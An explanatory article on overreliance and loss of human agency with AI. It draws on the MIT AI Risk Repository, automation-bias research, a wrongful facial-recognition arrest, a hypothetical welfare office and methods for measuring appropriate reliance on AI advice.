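# Loss of Human Agency and Overreliance on AI Across Economic Sectors

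## What overreliance and loss of human agency mean

Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency are two harms that can result from AI systems even when nobody misuses them. Overreliance means accepting or depending on an AI system's output when a person should have checked it, rejected it or done without it. People lose agency when they have less real power to make, steer, refuse or contest the decisions that shape their lives or work. Engineers and psychologists observed early forms of both problems in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, and they now also occur in hospitals, courts, schools and welfare offices.

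Overreliance and loss of human agency can occur together in a single decision. On 14 July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 49-year-old grandmother, at her home in Tennessee, and she stayed in jail until December. Janos reports in *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that police in West Fargo, North Dakota, had run a bank-fraud suspect's photo ID through the facial recognition service Clearview AI, which flagged Lipps as a match. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. Her bank records put her in Tennessee at the time of the crime, according to Ratanpal (2026) in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*.

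Fargo's police chief later admitted errors in the department's investigation, and the interim chief who followed said that it "could have been more complete". ABC News reports in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) that Lipps is suing for $10 million. Her claims include malicious prosecution, so intent is in dispute. By the police's own account, though, nobody set out to jail an innocent woman. They had a match, and apparently nobody made the routine check of whether she could have been at the bank.

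### The MIT definitions

The broadest definitions come from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT database that gathers more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into 24 subdomains. Two of these make up its domain of human-computer interaction. Subdomain 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers users "anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems" in ways that lead to emotional or material dependence, or to inappropriate relationships with AI or expectations of it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* adds that malicious actors may exploit this trust and that people may use AI where it is unsafe, such as in a medical emergency. Overreliance may also compromise autonomy and weaken social ties. Subdomain 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions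 that diminish human control. People may then feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled".

Each entry covers more than one problem. In its longer descriptions, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) puts under 5.1 both a person in a mental health crisis who gets destructive advice from a chatbot and a person who slowly withdraws from human company in favour of one. These problems can occur separately. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may never act on bad advice from it, and an accountant who copies a wrong figure from one may feel nothing for the software.

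Entry 5.2 is even more mixed. It covers an action (delegation), a feeling (disempowerment, as the entry words it) and a loss of ability (cognitive decline). An official may feel fully in charge while signing whatever the system proposes, and a doctor may keep every formal power but lose the skill to use it. The entry also covers organisations, which may hand control to AI to cut costs or keep up with competitors. If many do so in ways that are opaque and hard to challenge, Slattery and colleagues expect job losses and a growing sense of helplessness.

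The entries also overlap, since 5.1 ends with compromised autonomy and 5.2 begins with delegation, which is a form of reliance. This matters little in a catalogue, but anyone choosing a safeguard needs a clearer distinction. A warning that the software makes mistakes may correct a user's misplaced trust, but it won't help a benefit claimant who has nowhere to appeal.

### How a user behaves and who holds the power

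Overreliance describes how a user treats a system, while loss of agency describes who holds the power to decide, so the person who overrelies need not be the one who loses agency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines AI users as those who "use or rely on AI systems without significant modification", and affected stakeholders as those who feel the effects of AI decisions or outputs indirectly. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use. Only users can overrely on a system. Lipps was an affected stakeholder, since she never used Clearview AI and had no opportunity to refuse it. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) judged users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable to AI risks in general.

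People can overrely on automation while keeping full power to decide. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simplified flight simulation. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err but the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that required action and gave wrong instructions for another six.

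Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on their screens. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. They were free to ignore the aid, and they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94.

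Yet the students who had the aid did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the others. The whole gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right, where it raised the average number of correct responses from 71.85 to 83.03. On the other twelve events, the totals imply that students without the aid got nearly everything right and students with it got fewer than half. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and no passengers were at risk. But an organisation that looked only at the overall score would correctly conclude that the aid improved performance, and would not notice that its users missed most of its mistakes.

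People can also lose agency when nobody overrelies on AI. Some courts give judges a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant poses. The Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* points out that judges may feel pressure to conform to such assessments, and that defendants are judged on the behaviour of other people with similar profiles. A judge who feels no pressure, knows how often the score errs and gives it exactly the weight it deserves is relying on it appropriately. The defendant still faces a decision that rests partly on what strangers did, and evidence about her own conduct may not rebut the score. Judges generalised from past offenders long before they had software, so the loss of agency is a matter of degree, and depends on how much the score counts, whether the defendant may see it, and whether anyone will listen if she disputes it.

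### Agency and autonomy

Philosophers commonly call a person autonomous when she can act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in some important sense her own. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) separates two dimensions of autonomy, authenticity and agency. Authenticity concerns where a person's wants and beliefs come from, and manipulation or deception damages it. Agency is her ability to act on them, which requires real options and the power to carry out a choice.

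A recommendation system may show someone the same narrow range of videos until she wants no others. This narrows her preferences but leaves her agency largely intact, because she can still click on whatever she likes. An asylum seeker who knows what he wants but cannot get an official to reopen his file has the opposite problem. Rules against manipulation might help the viewer, but the asylum seeker needs a right of appeal. Much of the emotional dependence in subdomain 5.1 raises questions of authenticity, one of Prunkl's two dimensions, while loss of agency, meaning lost power over decisions, belongs to the other.

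Handing a task to a machine therefore does not necessarily reduce a person's agency. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that delegation can save time and money, and a person who lets software prepare her tax return because she would rather garden is exercising her autonomy. Her agency depends on whether she could still take the task back and would know when to do so.

### Decision support and automated decisions

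Institutions usually use a formal test to determine who decides. A decision-support system advises a person who formally makes the decision, while an automated decision takes effect without a person's judgment on the individual case. People can have different rights in each case, as Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026). Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has required safeguards for significant decisions that are based on personal data and made by automated processing alone. People subject to these decisions can obtain information about them, make representations, contest them and have a human intervene. The safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome.

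A deployer thus has a reason to point to the human in the process. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to summarise asylum cases and search policy information. It tells critics that trained caseworkers decide and that the tools "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, reports that claimants do not learn when AI has summarised their case, and that Home Office experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. This low figure does not prove that caseworkers trust the summaries blindly, since they may go back to the interview record every time, but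 the ministry's answer does not rule this out. A caseworker who reads only the summary cannot weigh what it leaves out, and claimants who do not know the summary exists cannot correct it.

The US Department of Homeland Security has reasoned similarly, declining to classify AI tools as high-risk because a human reviews their output. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, an opinion piece (Froude, 2026), calls this a fallacy. As a general inference it surely is one, since Skitka's students were reviewing output too. Even if the software stays the same, decision support can in effect become automated decision-making when caseloads grow until nobody has time to disagree with it. Huq argues that an older common-law duty covers part of the gap in Britain. A public authority must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides, and Huq thinks that an authority relying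 heavily on an AI recommendation should check the system's reliability as well as the facts of the case.

### From control rooms to chatbots

People have long worried that a human supervisor may supervise very little. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that once designers have automated everything they know how to automate in an industrial plant, the operator is left to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

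Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. He has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. He also lacks the feel for the plant's current state that manual operators used to get by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Monitoring is difficult too, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if the computer has the job because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the human should overrule it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The first generation of supervisors could draw on skills from their years of manual work, but their successors would never acquire those skills, a problem now known as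 deskilling.

Psychologists studying cockpits later identified a faster mechanism called automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and described automated cues as a shortcut that replaces the vigilant search for information. The shortcut produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction. Skill takes months or years to fade, but students in Skitka's experiment made both kinds of error within eight trials that together lasted little more than an hour.

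Overreliance can occur outside aviation and without advanced technology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes the UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system that used no AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Those who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty.

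Language models, the systems behind chatbots, removed some of the conditions that had limited such errors. The makers of a flight computer can test its advice on the events likely to arise in flight, but people ask chatbots about anything from dinner to careers and relationships. Users often have no equivalent of the gauges that Skitka's students could have checked. Slattery and colleagues note that convincing natural language can lead people to see human-like attributes in a system, trust it too much and follow its suggestions more readily. Errors can also be harder to see in text than on a gauge, because a false paragraph can read as smoothly as a true one.

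AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can reduce human agency more than systems that only give advice, because the user may never get advice to turn down. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes twelve ways in which interaction between people and agents fails. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* compares office work with agents to the plant Bainbridge described, since agents do the work while a human operator monitors them and may step in. A deployer can make the agent stop and ask for approval, which gives the operator some part in the work. Bainbridge discussed a similar remedy, requiring operators to keep a written log so that they have to look at the dials, but noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

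## How to tell these risks from misuse, disinformation and system failure

Anyone investigating a harm that involved AI can separate overreliance and loss of agency from other kinds of harm by asking four questions in order:

1. Did someone intend harm? If so, this is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to hurt or cheat people. Disinformation is misuse that works by spreading falsehoods to the public.
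2. Was the system's output false or faulty? If so, the system failed.
3. Did a person accept the output who could have caught the error? If so, this is overreliance.
4. Could anyone have decided otherwise, or contested the result? If not, people have lost agency, whatever the earlier answers were.

Intent comes first because a false output doesn't always mean the system is faulty. A chatbot that writes a forged letter has done what the forger asked. The third question applies only if there was an error to catch, but the fourth always applies. One event can fit several labels, since an official can carelessly accept a wrong result in a system that also allows no appeal. The arrest of Angela Lipps, for example, involved a system failure, apparent overreliance and a loss of agency, and intent is still in dispute.

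The third question is the hardest to answer fairly. A person could have caught an error only if she had the necessary evidence, time and knowledge, and the authority to act on the error. If she lacked any of these, the fault lies with whoever arranged her work.

These questions start from a harm, so they miss dependence that has not yet hurt anyone. An official who approves all of an AI system's recommendations without reading them is relying on it too much, even if they have all been right so far.

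### One welfare office, six cases

A hypothetical office pays housing benefit. A model estimates how likely each claimant is to be over the income limit, and an officer normally decides the claim with that score and the claimant's file in front of her. Claimants can ask a chatbot questions.

| Case | What happens | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Forged claims | A gang has a language model write 300 claims with false tenancy letters, and the office pays them. | Misuse |
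| Fake posts | A group floods social media with AI-written stories that claimants lose the right to vote. Eligible tenants stop applying. | Disinformation |
| Caught error | The model counts one job twice and wrongly gives a claimant a high score. The officer checks the payslips and pays. | System failure |
| Unopened payslips | The model makes the same mistake. The officer has time to check the payslips but stops the benefit without opening them. | Overreliance |
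| Closed decision | The score is accurate: a claimant is over the limit, because her employer paid three months' arrears at once. Software stops her benefit. No official can make an exception, and she has no way to object. | Loss of agency without error |
| Copied chatbot | A scammer puts up a copy of the office's chatbot. A claimant who trusts the original gives the copy her bank details. | Mixed: misuse that exploits trust |

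The model behaves identically in the case where the officer caught the error and the case where the payslips went unopened, so testing the model alone could not distinguish them. The office should record both. The caught error may have delayed the claimant by only a day, but the next officer who encounters the same mistake may be more rushed and miss it.

Small changes to the facts can change how a case is classified. Suppose the office doubles its caseload and moves payslips to a separate archive that takes an hour to search. The officer who stops the benefit can no longer realistically catch the error, and calling her overreliant would blame her for a decision her managers made. Or suppose the model gave the gang's forged claims low scores, so the officer skipped a routine check that would have shown twenty tenants in one flat. The gang still committed fraud, but it succeeded because the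 officer relied too heavily on the scores.

An investigator could easily miss the closed decision, because an audit would find that the score was accurate and nobody was careless. The claimant has still lost access to a person who could hear about the arrears and act on them, which she would have had in an office with a human decision-maker.

### How the MIT repository classifies causes

The MIT repository offers a more formal way to describe such cases. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery and colleagues classify risks by type of harm and by three causal factors. Entity is whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, with "other" for interactions between the two and for unclear cases. Intent is whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before deployment or after it, when end users and not just developers are using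 the product.

Slattery and colleagues applied this scheme to risks as their source documents presented them. The table gives percentages of the entries in each subdomain. "Other" includes cases where the document was unclear.

| Subdomain | Human | AI | Other entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 45 | 23 | 32 | 12 | 58 | 30 | 88 |
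| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 26 | 24 | 50 | 13 | 39 | 48 | 67 |
| False or misleading information | 4 | 87 | 9 | 9 | 58 | 32 | 75 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 72 | 11 | 17 | 89 | 0 | 11 | 90 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 81 | 6 | 13 | 82 | 1 | 17 | 94 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18 | 66 | 16 | 5 | 72 | 23 | 52 |

Overreliance and deliberate attacks both mostly happen once a system is in use, so timing does little to separate them. Another classification, *Astra* (2026), also places overreliance and malicious use at the same stage and treats intent as a separate factor. Intent distinguishes overreliance from fraud and disinformation. It does not distinguish overreliance from false information, since documents present 58 per cent of each as unintentional. Those two differ by entity, because documents mostly attribute false information to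 the AI system and overreliance more often to a human.

Loss of agency has no comparable profile, since its most common combination, at 35 per cent, is "other" for both entity and intent. Slattery and colleagues suggest that the literature may disagree about these risks, or that they may be more complex than others. The closed decision partly supports the second explanation, because a manager may have bought the software, a programmer may have left out an override and a ministry may have abolished appeals, with none of them expecting the combined result.

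The repository's definition of "intentional" also covers more than the first of the four questions. A manager who removes the override to save staff time expects officers to lose their discretion, so the repository counts that loss as intentional even though the manager meant no harm. Anyone comparing an organisation's records with the repository should therefore record separately whether someone meant harm and whether they expected the outcome.

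The percentages summarize how 74 documents describe risks and do not measure how often the harms occur. Overreliance and loss of agency have only a few dozen entries each, and a single reviewer coded each entry. The figures for intentional harm under fraud and disinformation are high partly by definition, since both subdomains belong to a domain called "malicious actors and misuse".

### Where the categories overlap

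The repository's definition of overreliance includes malicious actors who exploit a user's trust, which is what happens with the copied chatbot. Slattery and colleagues built their list from an earlier classification of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had a separate entry for the exploitation of trust, but the repository includes that risk under overreliance. For the copied chatbot, fraud is the better main label, because without the scammer the claimant would have lost nothing. But if the office's real chatbot regularly asks for bank details, the office has taught claimants the habit that the scammer exploits, and recording the case only as fraud would give nobody a reason to change that chatbot.

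False information overlaps with loss of agency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's definition of false information includes inaccurate beliefs that undermine users' autonomy. If the office's genuine chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and so loses a choice without any official deciding her case. One way to separate the two risks is to ask whether correct information would restore the person's choice. It would for this tenant, who could then apply, but the claimant in the closed decision may know every relevant fact and still be unable to do anything.

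Power centralisation, another of the repository's subdomains, covers the concentration of power and resources in the hands of those who own or control AI. Slattery and colleagues' longer description includes people who cannot get benefits because AI is embedded in services such as welfare, which could also describe the closed decision. Loss of agency concerns the people who can no longer decide, while power centralisation concerns whoever gains from that. Either risk can occur without the other. Fifty local offices could each install their own software with no right of appeal, leaving claimants powerless without concentrating power anywhere. Conversely, a single company could supply all fifty offices and leave every appeal route open.

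Although the domains overlap, Slattery and colleagues put each risk in its single most relevant category. Saeri and colleagues, who used the same categories in their expert survey, give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon. This plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so a coder has to choose between them.

Using one category per risk avoids double counting, but it hides risks that fit more than one category. If a coder files the copied chatbot under fraud, nobody who searches the database for overreliance will find it. The shares of entries filed under overreliance (4 per cent) and loss of agency (3 per cent) are therefore minimum figures for how often the documents touch on either subject. An organisation that keeps its own incident log can avoid much of this problem by recording one main category and any number of secondary ones.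 Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks reliably.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes misleading advice as a malfunction and automation bias as a systemic risk to human autonomy. The case of the unopened payslips would involve both, so putting it in only one category would lose information. The report also notes that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, which makes effects on it hard to measure.

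The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, could make overreliance harder to detect. The rules list overreliance under harms from human interaction, but coders must choose the first layer at which harm occurred and assign a wrong output that harmed the person it concerned to the system's capability. Under these rules, the unopened payslips would probably count as a capability failure, and the officer's part would not be recorded. A low count of overreliance in such a dataset may therefore reflect the rules more than users' behaviour.

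### Two meanings of "misuse"

The word "misuse" has two meanings that readers can confuse. In AI policy, it usually means using a system to do harm, as the gang does with its forged claims. But in research on automation, it can mean relying on a system too much. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) uses the word this way and notes that such overreliance can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. By this definition, the officer who left the payslips unopened misused the system.

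They pair misuse with disuse, the neglect or underuse of automation, which corresponds to underreliance. They argue that disuse commonly results from false alarms in systems whose designers ignored how rare the problem is. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 housing claims are fraudulent, and that a detector flags 9 of them along with 5 per cent of the honest ones. Of its nearly 60 flags, about 50 will be on honest claims. An officer who starts ignoring the detector because of these false alarms will also ignore the 9 correct flags.

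Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate work without due regard for how people will perform afterwards. This tends to leave operators with whatever tasks the automation did not take over, and it can encourage both misuse and disuse. Doubling the caseload and moving the payslips to a slow archive, as the managers did, would count as abuse in this sense, though not in the ordinary one.

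Later researchers kept this vocabulary. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) use the term "misuse" for inadvertent failures. One of their examples of poor partnership between people and automation is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They contrast such cases with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

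More recent work on AI mixes the meanings of "misuse". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies the word both to a user who relies on a chatbot's incorrect medical advice and to an attacker who tricks a model into writing malicious code. *Whose Risks Count?* classes any use of a system outside its provider's intended purpose as misuse. By that definition, an officer who treats a score as a final verdict, when its makers meant it only to put files in order, could be misusing the system without wishing anyone harm. Readers therefore can't assume that a figure for "misuse" counts only malicious acts without checking which definition it uses.

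### Matching the remedy to the harm

Each kind of harm calls for a different remedy. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for AI auditors, separates deliberate attacks from unintentional failures because attacks call for threat modelling (working out what an adversary might try) and failures call for quality assurance (checking whether a system does its job). The welfare office would need threat modelling against the gang and quality assurance to stop the model counting a job twice.

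However, intent alone does not distinguish these risks precisely enough. For intentional harm, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists checks on customers' identity, disruption of malicious uses and stronger security. For unintentional harm, it lists better accountability and analysis of why failures occurred. Both sets of measures are sensible for the welfare office, but they do not distinguish an inaccurate model from an inattentive officer or a decision that nobody can reverse. The second, third and fourth questions make those distinctions.

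The office should correct the model that made the caught error and look for other claims with the same mistake. It should address the unopened payslips by changing the officer's work, such as by putting the payslips beside the score and occasionally testing whether officers notice errors. A better model would make such errors rarer, but it would not show whether officers catch those that remain. The office can counter the fake posts by publishing corrections and asking the platforms to remove the accounts. It can have the copied chatbot taken down and tell claimants that the genuine one will never ask for bank details.

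Organisations may neglect unintentional harm because deliberate harm attracts more attention. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, observes that debate about open systems has concentrated on people with bad intentions. It argues that this debate often overlooks inappropriate deployments and the actions of well-meaning developers, which help explain many of today's most pressing AI risks. A benefits office with the same focus might respond to a rise in wrongly stopped payments by demanding more identity documents, which would burden honest claimants without correcting the model's mistake.

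None of these measures would help the claimant in the closed decision. The model is already accurate, there is no attacker to stop, and training does little for officers who have no power to act. She needs an official with the authority to make an exception, and a way to reach that official. The same appeal route would help the claimant whose payslips went unopened, who could use it to insist that somebody read them.

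## How to measure overreliance on AI advice

To measure overreliance, a researcher has to know what a person would have decided without the AI. If a housing officer stops a benefit after a model recommended stopping it, the researcher can't tell from the decision alone whether she deferred to the model or read the claimant's payslips and reached the same conclusion.

In the standard experiment, participants judge a case alone, see the AI's advice, and then keep or change their answer. Psychologists first used this design to study advice between people. Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying on the system did follow its advice more, but their questionnaire scores explained only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it.

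### Two reliance rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn the two answers into a pair of rates. They leave out every case in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell from such a case whether she relied on the AI or on herself. From the remaining cases they calculate:

- the correction rate: the share of a person's wrong first answers that she corrects when the advice is right
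- the retention rate: the share of her right first answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call the correction rate "relative AI reliance" and the retention rate "relative self-reliance". A low correction rate points to underreliance, and a low retention rate points to overreliance. They doubt that anyone will reach 100 per cent on both, because some AI errors are random and occur without warning.

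Suppose the housing office gives an officer 200 old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. She has to say whether each claimant is over the income limit. The model alone is right on 170 claims and the officer alone on 150.

| Who is right at first | Claims | What the officer does after seeing the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 130 | Keeps the shared answer | 130 |
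| Only the model | 40 | Switches on 34 | 34 |
| Only the officer | 20 | Holds firm on 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the shared wrong answer | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 172 |

Her correction rate is 34 out of 40, or 85 per cent, and her retention rate is 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent. Her final score of 172 is well above the 150 she scored alone, but only just above the 170 she would have scored by accepting all of the model's advice. If she had always chosen correctly between the model's answer and her own, she would have scored 190.

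The model gave wrong recommendations on 30 claims. On ten of them, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. The advice could have misled her on the other 20, and it did on 12 of them, or 60 per cent. Without her first answers, the office might have measured overreliance by counting all 22 wrong decisions, or 73 per cent of the 30 claims.

### What acceptance and override rates leave open

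The officer and the model disagree on 60 claims, and she accepts the model's answer on 46 of them, or 77 per cent. This figure alone is a poor measure of how well she uses the advice. A colleague with the same first answers might also accept 46 recommendations, but include all 40 on which only the model was right and just six on which only the model was wrong, and score 184. Another might accept 26 of those 40 and all 20 on which only the model was wrong, and score 156.

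Override rates have the same weakness. The officer overrides the model on 14 of the 200 claims, or 7 per cent. Eight of those overrides correct an error and six replace a right answer with a wrong one, so her score is the model's 170 plus eight minus six, or 172. (The same calculation works for any yes-or-no task.) A supervisor who sees only the 7 per cent cannot tell whether the officer overrides too often or too rarely. If the model had been right on 198 claims, at least 12 of the 14 overrides would have been mistakes, and 7 per cent would have been too high.

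The officer's six bad overrides are cases of underreliance, which can do as much harm as overreliance and is easier to miss, because an official who disagrees with a machine looks diligent. Schemmer and colleagues found a great deal of underreliance when they asked about 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. Participants who got the advice without explanations had a correction rate of 30 per cent. Their retention rate was 72 per cent, from which the researchers concluded that people could recognise wrong advice quite well.

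The two rates together suggest otherwise. A retention rate of 72 per cent means that participants gave up a right answer in 28 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, and they gave up a wrong answer in 30 per cent of the cases where it was right. They seldom switched, and they were almost as likely to follow bad advice as good. The housing officer is better at telling good advice from bad, since she switches on 85 per cent of the claims where only the model is right and 60 per cent of those where only she is right.

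A change in a system's design can also move the two rates in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised the correction rate compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered the retention rate compared with no explanation. Averaging the two rates can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (38 per cent of cases) than without them (40 per cent).

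### When accepting everything is the best policy

Accepting a wrong recommendation can be reasonable. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, advice and first answer, and picks the answer with the better expected result. If all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal decision-maker accepts the advice whenever it is more likely to be right than the person's own first answer, given that information.

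When the housing officer and the model disagree, the model is right two times out of three. If nothing in the files helps her tell good recommendations from bad ones, her best policy is to accept all 60 recommendations and score 170. Her retention rate would then be zero, the worst possible, even though she made no avoidable mistake. The office could let the model decide alone without losing accuracy, but it would lose someone who could hear that a claimant's income was back pay, and neither rate measures that loss.

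The best policy also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Accepting all of the model's advice corrects 40 of the officer's answers and makes 20 of her correct answers wrong. If each mistake the model introduces, such as stopping a benefit that a family needs, does more than twice the harm of each mistake it removes, she would do better to ignore the model.

If the files do contain enough clues to identify every bad recommendation, the ideal score is 190. The officer's 172 is only two above the model's 170 and 18 short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall in two. An ideal decision-maker who accepted the model's answer as often as the officer did, 46 times, would score 184. The officer therefore lost six right answers by accepting too often, which they call reliance loss, and 12 by accepting on the wrong claims, which they call discrimination loss. Telling the officer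 to trust the model less would address only the reliance loss.

This division resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues noticed in earlier research. Suppose the officer had held firm on only four of the 20 claims instead of eight. She would score 168, less than the model alone, which suggests that she should rely on it more. Yet 16 of her 22 reliance errors would come from accepting bad advice, which suggests that she should rely on it less. Both statements are true, but her main problem is that she cannot tell good advice from bad.

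Real participants seem to have the same problem. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants accepted its advice somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from accepting it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from also using their answers. That experiment could therefore hardly have shown people improving on the AI.

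### What people and AI achieve together

Most studies do not report the two rates, but many compare the final score with the scores of people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, in standard deviations), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

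The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One group of experimenters found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People classifying images of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People judging hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was below the AI's own score, so their bad overrides outnumbered their good ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

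Results also varied by task. Combinations showed a performance loss when people chose between set options (*g* = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Nearly all these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The 420 papers yielded 1,955 comparisons, which showed much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters measured how the AI performed alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

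In both analyses the results varied greatly between experiments, so an organisation cannot assume the average applies to its own staff. A hospital or benefits office that wants to know whether its staff improve on the AI has to measure the performance of the staff alone, the AI alone, and both together.

### Experiments with language models

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiments on overreliance. They concern "cognitive surrender", the paper's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants were given seven reasoning puzzles, each designed so that a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and defend the tempting wrong answer to others.

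People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong. The difference between 71 and 32 per cent is a large effect by the usual standard (Cohen's *h* of 0.81). Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

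Participants opened the chat on only about half the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. This figure probably overstates overreliance. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, so some participants would have made the same mistake alone, and Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer that could identify them. The drop from 46 to 32 per cent is better evidence of harm, though it includes people who never opened the chat.

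For the same reason, "surrender" is a stronger word than the data support. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, Shaw and Nave classify the response as surrender in 73 per cent of the cases where someone consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer. They recorded what people answered, so someone who worked hard at a puzzle and fell for the tempting answer counts the same as someone who copied it from the chatbot. They also accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

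In another of their experiments, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered scores, but participants still scored much higher with right advice than with wrong advice. In a separate experiment, participants who earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in a control group. Because these participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

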